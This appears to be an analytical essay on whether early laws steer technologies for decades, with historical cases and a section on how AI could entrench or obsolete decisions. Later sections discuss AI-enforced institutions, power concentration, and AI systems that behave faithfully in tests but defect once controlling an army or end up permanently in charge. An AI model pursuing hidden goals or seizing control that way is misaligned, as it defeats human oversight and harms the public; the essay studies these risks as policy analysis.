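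Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and the theory. They showed that David had relied on dubious experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. They also argued that the owner of a better product can sell it below cost until it catches on and recover the money later. In the example above, B's owner would pay the 63 units. In an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), no market stayed with an inferior product. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of path dependence was of limited use to historians and could mislead policymakers.

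Most of this dispute is about whether markets get stuck with bad technologies, but the argument about AI law does not depend on whether they do. Two technologies might work equally well while one concentrates power in fewer hands. A law that decided between them would change society even if economists saw no inefficiency.

A law can also come after one technology has nearly won. In Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, Parliament chose a railway gauge, or distance between the rails, that already had several times as much track as its main rival. Puffert explains that this gauge came from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the Act as a political decision that settled a technological conflict, the "gauge war" between railways. But Parliament probably hastened a victory that Stephenson's habits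 and the need for connecting lines had already made likely.

In 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner reached a conclusion like Arthur's without any mathematics. He wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technique, and that this freedom vanishes as they commit equipment, money and habits to it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells one of his examples. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which suited large farms that could afford it. An organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests, but by then the machine had spread and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs.

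Policymakers may not use their latitude well. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and she argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

### Nuclear weapons and reactors

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to dispose of them once international controls were working. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan while the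 Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

The plan probably had little chance of success, though if it could have succeeded, its failure was among the most important policy outcomes of the century. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and neither government trusted the other enough to disarm or open itself to inspection first. Some historians blame Baruch for insisting on removing the veto, a demand that was not in the American report on which he based his plan. Even without that demand, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners inspect its territory while only the United States had the bomb.

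Domestic law could make more of a difference. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission a monopoly over nuclear materials and reactors, and a second Act in 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence. The alternative was for the government to build power stations itself. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill to start doing so, but the House narrowly rejected it. Congress then capped the damages that reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. It meant the cap to last ten years but has since extended it to 2065.

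After the 1973 oil crisis, France's state-owned electricity company built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and nuclear power now supplies around two thirds of French electricity. The share is about a fifth in the United States, where many utilities ordered reactors of varying designs. American regulation also became stricter. A 1971 court ruling made the Atomic Energy Commission examine environmental effects much more thoroughly, and in 1974 Congress gave the job of regulating reactors to a new agency that did not also promote them.

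Utilities in the United States had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because growth in electricity demand had fallen by more than half after 1973 and borrowing had become expensive. Many people blame the accident or these rules for the decline of nuclear construction there, and both may have raised costs. Geography mattered too, since the United States had plenty of coal and gas and France had little of either. Arthur's theory also gives less reason to expect lock-in here. He thought most ways of generating power show diminishing returns, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, and would share the market.

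Increasing returns were stronger in the contest between types of reactor. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and the first large American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957, grew out of that programme. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the resulting head start, together with government support, let this design beat rivals that might have been as good or better. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to water-cooled reactors. A military buyer's choice therefore steered the technology, and no legislature debated what it would mean for civilian power. The objection about coal and demand does not undermine Cowan's account, because coal and demand affect how many reactors a country builds more than which kind. His account cannot establish how different the world would be with another kind of reactor.

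### The internet

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, a competitor that did not moderate. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason to leave everything up. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post and lets them remove material without losing that protection.

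A realistic alternative was to protect services only until someone told them a post was unlawful. Congress could have written that rule, and after 1996 courts could have read Section 230 that way. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 1997, in a case against America Online, and other courts followed. Congress did not substantially narrow the protection until 2018, when it removed some of it in cases about sex trafficking.

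The social media companies that grew under this rule are among the most valuable in the world, but there are good reasons to doubt that Section 230 deserves as much of the credit as its supporters often give it. Section 230 does not cover copyright, for which Congress adopted a weaker rule in 1998 that requires services to take material down after a complaint. YouTube grew enormously under the weaker rule, although copyright was its greatest legal danger. The European Union also adopted conditional protection in 2000, and Europeans took up social media just as eagerly. American companies had other advantages, including venture capital and a huge home market in one language.

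The European comparison has a weakness, because the services that Europeans joined had mostly started in the United States. A conditional rule might have discouraged small American start-ups that could not afford to investigate complaints. Even so, some form of social media would very likely have appeared without Section 230. The law's clearer effect is that people harmed by a post can usually sue only its author, and that platforms decide for themselves how much to moderate.

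The difference is larger and more lasting in privacy. The European Community adopted a general data protection directive in 1995, while the Clinton administration said in 1997 that the private sector should lead on internet commerce. In 2000 a majority of the US Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy. Congress didn't pass one, the commission's next chairman dropped the request, and 25 years later the country still had no general privacy law. Meanwhile, companies built an advertising business on personal data. These legal differences also affect how companies train AI. Leach notes that in 2024 Meta let users opt out of having their data used to train its Llama models only if they were in the EU, where the law protected them.

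It is harder to say how much the early decision caused. Leach cites the historian Fred Turner, who says that a libertarian view of the internet had reached Congress, boardrooms and ordinary homes by the end of the 1990s. Those beliefs could have produced both the hands-off policy and the companies that benefited from it. A privacy law in 2000 would have faced opposition from people who held them, and lobbyists could have weakened it later. But the advertising companies were still small when Congress declined to act, so opposing them would have been much easier then than it was later.

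### The lessons California's advisers drew

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws part of its evidence from the history of other technologies. It concludes that early choices about design and governance can shape a technology for decades, and that opportunities to make policy do not last indefinitely.

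Bommasani and colleagues use internet security as their main example. Engineers designed the early network for a small group who trusted one another. Specialists were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online, and it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. Many more parties came to depend on the original design as the network passed from a defence research project to commercial companies, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that by then it was too late to secure the network's foundations.

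This is good evidence of increasing returns in technology, but its implications for law are less clear. Engineers working for the Defense Department made the important choices, and it is hard to know what law Congress could have passed in 1980 to make the network secure without making it too cumbersome to spread. But the government was paying for the project, so it could have asked for better security without passing a law.

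Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for publicity that cast doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous", and weak federal rules displaced stronger efforts by the states. In 1998 the largest companies reached a settlement with state governments that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Governments had regained the chance to regulate, but only after decades of avoidable deaths. Energy companies similarly modelled global warming accurately from the 1970s while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessments would have let governments act earlier.

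Their successful examples give less support to the idea that the opportunity to regulate a technology passes. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, more than sixty years after Americans began driving. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Seat belts have nonetheless saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. Building codes also change continually as engineers learn more. Bommasani and colleagues reply that AI is developing many times faster than cars did, so society has only a fraction of the time to regulate it.

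Besides speed, the car and the internet differ in whether one company can make a useful change alone. A car maker can add seat belts to next year's model without waiting for anyone else, but a new network protocol is of little use until other people adopt it. David's three conditions applied to the internet but mostly not to the car. Late regulation should therefore be much harder where many products depend on a shared design than where a regulator can change each product separately.

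### The problem with choosing cases

Bommasani and colleagues say that they concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed what happened. That is a sensible way to learn how law can affect a technology, but it cannot show how often law does so. Historians tend to write about the moments that look decisive in hindsight, and few people write about laws like the Audio Home Recording Act.

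A fairer test would start with a list of early technology laws, compiled without regard to what became of them. Freitas-Groff did something like this for state policy by collecting close votes whether or not anyone still remembered them. On such a list, laws overtaken by the market might well outnumber those that steered a technology.

Even cases not chosen for their outcomes can mislead, because whatever produced the law may also have produced the outcome. Rivalry between the superpowers defeated the Baruch Plan and drove the arms race. Enthusiasm for the early internet attracted investors and discouraged regulators. Studying a law that governed something its drafters had never considered helps separate the law's effect from the effects of its causes.

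### Genetically modified crops

European law on genetically modified crops meets that condition. In June 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate such crops through existing agencies and statutes, and to assess their risks by their traits rather than by the method that produced them. In practice the agriculture department still reviewed most of these crops, because developers usually inserted genetic material from organisms that it classed as plant pests. In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives that regulated organisms based on how they were made. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism needed prior approval, even if a conventionally bred plant with the same trait would have needed none.

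Europe could have chosen otherwise. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which most western European governments belonged, had advised in 1986 that there was no scientific basis for special legislation on the technique. European Commission officials also disagreed among themselves.

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and these crops now cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton in the United States. The EU approved a few such crops, then approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

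The directives explain only part of this gap. In 1996, months before the first modified soya reached Europe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and trust in food regulators collapsed. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets removed them from their own-brand products. European farmers also had less to gain, since they grow little soya or cotton. The 1990 directives did not forbid the crops, and governments that wanted to block them might have found a way under an American-style law. The effect on what Europeans eat has been smaller than the effect on what they plant, because European farm animals eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

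Gene editing is a better test. With CRISPR, a method developed in 2012, a breeder can make a small change to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The result can be identical to a plant that arose by chance or through older methods. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old rules applied to gene editing, because the law defined a modified organism by how people had altered it and exempted only techniques with a long record of safe use. Plants that breeders had changed at random with radiation or chemicals therefore stayed exempt, while plants with a single deliberate edit needed full approval.

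A legal trigger chosen in 1990, by legislators who had no view on CRISPR, determined how Europe treated the technology for more than seven years after the 2018 ruling. The ruling did not simply reflect what European governments wanted at the time. The Commission's own scientific advisers called for a change in the law within months, and member states asked for a study of the options in 2019. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreement would exempt many edited plants from most of the rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them.

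Events in England support this reading. Britain left the EU in 2020, and in 2023 Parliament passed an Act that loosened the rules for gene-edited plants in England. The climate and the farms had not changed, and the public had lived through the same food scares as the rest of Europe. The comparison is imperfect because British governments had long been friendlier to genetic modification than many others in the EU, but EU law had kept them from acting on that view.

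The EU would have changed the law sooner if enough of its members had wanted to, but the earlier choice still had an effect. If Europe had adopted a product-based law in 1990, the same veto players would probably have made new restrictions just as hard to pass in 2018.

Of the four cases, genetically modified crops hold up best against the sceptic's objections, at least for gene editing. But the stakes were modest, since the law only delayed some crop varieties and led plant breeders to take their work elsewhere. The stakes with nuclear weapons were far higher, so neither superpower would risk disarming first. AI policy includes decisions of both kinds. A statute's definition of a covered model may resemble the European directives, whereas a treaty to limit military AI would face the difficulties that defeated the Baruch Plan.

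## How AI could lengthen or shorten the reach of a decision

Every law whose lifespan has been measured so far relied on people to write, enforce or repeal it. Those people died, lost office, changed their minds and sometimes refused orders, which limited how long a decision could last. A ruler who wanted a law to outlive him had to depend on successors he could not fully control and soldiers who might stop obeying.

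AI could weaken these limits and let a few decisions last far longer than any law has. It could also change the world so quickly that most of today's rules soon become obsolete. Both could happen at the same time to different decisions.

### Storing a goal for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), the source of MacAskill's preferred definition of lock-in, argues that AI could make decisions last longer. According to the paper, AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper only briefly discusses whether anyone would want to build one.

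Such an institution would need an exact record of its goal. A written constitution preserves words, but later judges have to work out how its drafters would have applied them to cases nobody had imagined. An institution with AGI could instead keep a digital copy of an AI system, or of a human brain if scientists learn to emulate one, and ask it how the goal applies to new cases. Computers can copy a file without loss. In one simple kind of error correction, a machine stores every digit three times and, if one of the three changes by accident, resets it to match the other two. Copies in many places would protect the record from any local disaster.

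The AI systems that run the institution must also keep pursuing that goal. Human officials want other things too, such as status and survival. Developers could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies before giving it any power, and might learn to read its reasoning directly. But the system would have to keep learning about the world, and what it learned might gradually alter its values. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that, for a difficult decision, the institution could start up the original version of the AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgment. They also suggest consulting several systems with slightly different backgrounds and taking a majority vote. If each of five systems had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

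Voting among AI systems doesn't help if they share a flaw, because a misleading argument that fools one would fool them all. An institution could try to keep its AI away from such arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or technological progress. It would still need a way to recognise a dangerous argument without falling for it.

The institution must also survive threats from outside. Natural disasters are the smaller problem. The few that could threaten civilisation would mostly do so by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for several years, and an AI civilisation could prepare with energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. Human opponents are the larger problem, and here Finnveden and his co-authors assume a "dominant institution", which at least for a time has no military or economic rival. It could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, and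 watch for attempts to build weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution.

A lot depends on that assumption. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, object that no such dominant institution has ever existed. They think the main question about lock-in is how one could emerge, which has more to do with politics than with technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights help stop anyone from becoming so dominant. The groups these arrangements protect would have little reason to hand their power to an institution that none of them could later change. They can already bind one another through contracts and legislation, which vary in how strict they are and how long they last.

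Finnveden and his co-authors concede that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goal they could not later change. This is a good reason to think that a working democracy would not choose lock-in. It is less reassuring about a coup or a war, in which the losers cannot refuse.

A law could set the goal that such an institution preserves, for example a ban on certain weapons. But no law can make the safeguards work, and somebody would first have to gain enough power to set up the institution.

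### MacAskill's other mechanisms

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes more ways for effects to last. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly but always settles in one slot. This is his reply to people who say that the effects of our actions will wash out because history has always been in flux. He expects the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how far apart the possible outcomes are) to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

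AI could most directly extend a law's reach by enforcing a constitution. A government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then design all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's rulings on disputes. Copies of the original AGI would check later versions, which MacAskill compares to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The legal text would determine what lasts, including any mistakes in it. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to it. Both arrangements depend on whether engineers can build and inspect such systems, which a legislature cannot decide.

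Power could also become concentrated in one country, alliance or person. MacAskill thinks AI may set off an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities grow faster and faster and a small lead soon becomes decisive. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, he puts the chance that one starts within ten years at more than one in three. A single world power would have no outside competition pushing it to change. Before that point, domestic law can determine whether a president or a company may command powerful AI systems alone. It has less influence over which country is ahead, although export controls or research funding might decide a close race. Once somebody controls every army, a law restrains them only if the AI systems in those armies follow it.

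Laws about who owns what in space could matter for a very long time. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first could hold it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so the race to settle them could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The effects of that choice could last for an extremely long time if settlers obeyed the rule, but whether star systems are easy to defend depends on physics and technology.

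Goldstein and Salib doubt that first ownership matters so much. Rockefeller and Carnegie once had enormous leads over their rivals, but Standard Oil and U.S. Steel do not control the world's oil and steel markets now. Owners trade, other people invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib conclude that resources end up with whoever can use them best, regardless of who had them first. But sellers get paid, so the first owner of a star system can trade it away and still be rich. They acknowledge that when bargaining costs almost nothing, the remaining question is largely who starts with what. The first allocation could therefore still matter a great deal for the distribution of power.

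Other mechanisms would stop values from changing between generations. If rulers no longer aged, or could copy their minds onto computers, death would no longer bring in successors with different views. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Term limits and inheritance taxes would have to replace some of the turnover in power and wealth that death now causes, so laws on them would matter more.

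People may also become able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, most of which MacAskill expects to be AI. A dictator would hardly need surveillance if he could design every new citizen to like the regime. A democracy could freeze its moral views if each generation designed the next to agree with it. Legislatures could limit which preferences makers may build in. They would have a smaller role in self-modification, where people alter their own minds, for example to become unable to doubt their religion, because social pressure could spread that practice without legislation.

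MacAskill also expects new inventions, which have often undermined those in power, to become rarer even without legal limits, once people have discovered most of what there is to discover.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A decision could have permanent effects even if none of these technologies exists yet. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first secure its power for only ten years. It uses those ten years to secure its power for another 20, then uses the 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with a rocket leaving the Earth.

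Whether a government can hold power indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the last. The government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk per period instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling.

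Rules on emergency powers, elections or the command of police AI could stop this process at the start by preventing a leader from securing the first ten years. A law can also begin a process that its drafters would have welcomed. MacAskill thinks the US Constitution may turn out to be an example. If the United States were first to build AI far more capable than people, and AI-enforced institutions then preserved its liberal values, the founders would have shaped the distant future through a document written in 1787.

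### Rules that outlive their subject

Most AI rules are more likely to have the opposite problem of becoming moot, meaning that they no longer affect anything important even if nobody repeals them. The Audio Home Recording Act stayed in force after home copying had moved to machines it did not cover. If AI speeds up invention in general, the same could happen to many more laws.

Freitas-Groff's gap of about 40 percentage points helps to show how much this matters. Suppose that passing a policy raises the chance that it is in force by 40 points in every year, and that each year there is a 5% chance that the policy becomes moot for good. The chance that it still matters falls to 95% after one year, 0.95² after two, and so on. The expected number of policy-years that passage adds is:

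0.4 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.4 / 0.05 = 8

Without obsolescence, the same gap would add 40 policy-years in the first century alone. Eight years is not the "decades" of Winter's claim.

The estimate of eight is rather low, because the gap is much wider than 40 points in the early years, when the policy is least likely to be moot. If the gap instead starts at 100 points and narrows at the rate Freitas-Groff found, passage adds about 16 policy-years. The answer is very sensitive to the rate of obsolescence:

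| Yearly chance that the policy becomes moot | Policy-years added, gap always 40 points | Policy-years added, gap narrowing from 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 56 |
| 2% | 20 | 33 |
| 5% | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 2 | 5 |

Nobody knows the right rate. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the expected gain with the narrowing gap is about 30 policy-years, the average of 56 and 5. Almost all of that gain comes from the 1% case, where the rate is probably low because AI has changed little. A law about AI may therefore last longest in the futures where it has the least effect, good or bad.

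These figures also leave out anything that a policy causes after it becomes moot. A licensing rule might matter for only eight years, but in that time it could let one company get far enough ahead to influence every later rule. A law with a 5% chance of becoming moot each year has a 60% chance of still mattering after ten years. If a struggle over who controls the most powerful AI came then, the law could affect the outcome, and that outcome might last.

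### Cheaper lobbying

AI might also shorten the life of rules that still matter. If laws survive largely because people stop paying attention to them, as Freitas-Groff thinks, AI could put them at risk by making them easier to scrutinize and challenge. A trade association could have an AI agent read the whole statute book, pick out clauses that cost its members money, and draft the repeal bill and the letters to legislators. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to process information and monitor compliance. They are writing about markets, but lobbying involves much of the same work.

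If AI makes lobbying cheaper, the rules most at risk will be those that nobody is prepared to defend. Suppose that repealing an obscure reporting rule would save an industry $1 million, and that a campaign for repeal has a one-in-four chance of success. The industry would not pay $400,000 for the campaign, but it would pay $100,000. If the rule's supporters used the same AI tools to reduce the chance of repeal to one in 20, even the $100,000 campaign would not be worthwhile.

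Easier repeal is a weaker reason than obsolescence to expect AI to shorten the reach of laws. Even if AI helps legislators draft a repeal bill well, a president or another veto player can still block it. Legislators also have limited time, and many AI-written proposals could leave them with less attention for each one, which would tend to preserve existing law. Goldstein and Salib think AI may also help people commit credibly to contracts, so some agreements could become harder to escape.

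### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could keep control for as long as William MacAskill imagines in *What We Owe the Future*. In his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One power could take over and impose its values, or many groups could compete until the fittest values prevailed.

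Hanson finds the takeover story poorly supported. He argues that immortality does not bring dominance, because it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. It doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing lasting control is a single AI system very quickly outgrowing everyone else, which he doubts will happen. In *Will World Government Rot?* he adds that complex software tends to decay over time, and that species adapted to a stable environment may too. A world government adapted to having no rivals might decay in the same way.

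The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* address part of this problem. Software decays largely because people keep patching it and the systems around it change, but a stored copy of the original stays the same. An institution that could consult its original could check its values against it, which no firm or nation has been able to do. But it might also become worse at surviving in a world that has changed since the original was stored, and groups more willing to change might overtake it.

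A reader of MacAskill's summary for Forethought asks whether several lasting institutions with conflicting values would bring back natural selection. That could happen, unless one of them defeated the rest or defence became so much easier than attack that none could remove another. Finnveden and his co-authors also mention that competition will not favour one set of values over another if AI systems are equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate values.

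Hanson's objections are much stronger against the claim that a decision's effects could be permanent than against the claim that they could last for decades. An AI-run institution with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 67% chance of surviving 40 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 1,000 years.

MacAskill's book suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. Hanson replies that a central power able to enforce such measures could itself cause lock-in, probably sooner than competition would. MacAskill recognises a related problem he calls the lock-in paradox: society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A law meant to prevent lock-in could therefore contribute to it, depending on who controls the body that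 enforces the law.

### Control across great distances

If people settle other stars, distance will also limit control. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. If Andy cheated, Earl might keep his side for two million years before finding out.

One dangerous colony might be enough to destroy the rest. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that without very widespread and effective governance, somebody will almost inevitably cause a disaster that ends galactic civilisation, because the small chances add up. If each of a billion star systems had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

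*far coordination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a colony and its parent civilisation could exchange information every million years or so and investigate any surprising differences. This works only if the colony is near enough. The nightwatchman proposal avoids the delay by putting an AI on every departing spacecraft. The AI would enforce a short list of rules locally, stop any further craft from leaving without a copy of the AI on board, and accept rule changes from a legitimate authority.

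The proposal's supporters at Forethought admit that it would be a lock-in event and that a bug shared by every copy of the AI would endanger every colony. They would probably oppose it unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules.

Distance is a serious objection to claims about millions of years, but it matters little for the next few decades, when governments on Earth can communicate almost instantly. It also means a law about what spacecraft must carry would have to pass before they left.

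### Whether AI can hold fixed values

AI-enforced institutions would work only if developers could give an AI a lasting goal and know that they had succeeded. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that casts doubt on this. They hold that knowing a mind was trained on data tells us little about what it will want outside that training. An AI that enforced a constitution faithfully in every test might therefore stop doing so once it controlled an army. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents with their own goals could come into conflict with human leaders, much as human subjects do, and might demand a share of the wealth.

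Finnveden and his co-authors accept that people currently understand less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans, but suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. If it remained unsolved, ordinary politics would not necessarily return, because AI could end up permanently in charge if developers kept building more capable systems that they could not control. Its values would then last even though no legislature had chosen them, and law would have mattered mainly in whether it allowed the systems to be built.

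A government could also entrench itself for decades with much less control over AI than it would take to make an AI keep the same goal for a thousand years. If police and military AI systems obeyed whoever operated them, a leader would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

### Decisions that could outlast the upheaval

A rule can survive rapid change only if the things it refers to still exist and still matter. Technical thresholds are likely to become outdated. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers learn each year to build an equally capable model with half as much. After five years they need only one thirty-second of the original amount, so a model the law was meant to cover falls far below the threshold. Lists of required safety tests will probably become outdated too, as developers build different kinds of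 system.

Technical wording does not always become outdated quickly, though. The EU's 1990 definition of a genetically modified organism was broad enough to cover gene editing 28 years later.

Questions about power should stay relevant for longer, because whatever AI can do in 2050, somebody or something will command armed forces and control the most productive machines. If a law lets one official direct police AI without a court's approval, that official may gain enough power to block any later change. Rights can also last, because people who can vote, own property or go to court can use those rights to defend them. The same might be true of AI agents if legislatures gave them rights. A successful coup could overturn any of these arrangements, but they still serve a purpose as the technology improves.

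Procedures for change could last longest, since they determine how other rules adapt. A computing threshold might become useless within five years, while the clause that lets an agency revise it could stay useful for decades. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Goldstein and Salib think democracy's ability to correct errors will become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and lock-in becomes easier. Voters don't have to know which policy is best if they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

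If AI systems enforced a constitution, its amendment procedure would matter even more. Judges have often adapted old provisions by reinterpreting them, and officials have sometimes declined to enforce them. If AI systems prevented both, amendment might be the only lawful way left to correct a mistake.

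## Whether the coming years are unusually decisive

Winter's claim is about the coming years in particular, and his remark about urgency makes sense only if waiting has a downside. The lasting influence of laws doesn't establish that, because a law passed in 2046 could last as long as one passed in 2026 and steer a technology just as firmly.

The philosopher Derek Parfit went much further than Winter. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors, and would have to use that power wisely for a few centuries to survive. MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that a version of this claim is probably false, though he has since partly changed his mind.

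### MacAskill's case against the hinge

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do with a unit of resources spent then rather than invested. He chose this definition for donors deciding whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future needs a strong reason to spend it today, such as living at an exceptionally influential time. MacAskill therefore tests the claim that people alive now are among the most influential (say, the top million) of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

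He thinks a person with no other evidence should reason as if they were drawn at random from the whole population. The chance that a given person among Scotland's roughly 5.4 million is one of its 100 funniest is about one in 54,000. By the same reasoning, if 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million.

Strong enough evidence can raise this starting probability, or prior. By Bayes's rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill says that a medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take a factor of more than 10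 million. The arguments that AI or extinction risk makes this century special are informal, and he doubts they deserve more weight than one good trial.

He also finds the conclusion suspicious. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Current events are easier to notice than future ones, which could lead to such a mistake. People who want more work on catastrophic risks may also be too ready to believe that the risks are high.

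MacAskill also argues that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery as natural, and had never heard of most threats to human survival. That person would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. If knowledge keeps growing, perhaps people today should also pass their money on to later generations.

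### Disputes about the starting probability

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes a vast future. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

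Allowing for a short future greatly raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential present and future people. This possibility alone adds 10% of 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to the prior, however many people live in the other cases. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible population and then average the results. Dividing a million by the average future population gives too low a figure, because a few enormous futures dominate that average.

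Mogensen's figure is over a thousand times higher than one in 100 million, but it is the prior for a different claim. It remains very unlikely that humanity has an enormous future and people alive now are also among its most influential members.

Toby Ord prefers a prior that falls over time, because extinction or the permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, and if it happens early it cannot happen later. Under a rule that goes back to Laplace, an event that has not happened in n periods has a chance of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century is about one in 2,000. But recent centuries contain far more people. Ord estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so measuring time in lives instead of years raises the chance to about one in 20.

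MacAskill replies that the answer depends heavily on when the count begins, and that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. Under it, for example, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever. Ord would restrict the rule to events that prevent their own repetition. This seems reasonable, because one strong person does not stop a stronger one from being born. Even so, a high chance of lock-in this century would not show that anyone alive could influence it.

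Other critics point out that if humanity has a vast future, anyone alive today is already extraordinarily early, among the first hundred billion or so of many trillions of people. Being this early makes it much less surprising that we would also be influential.

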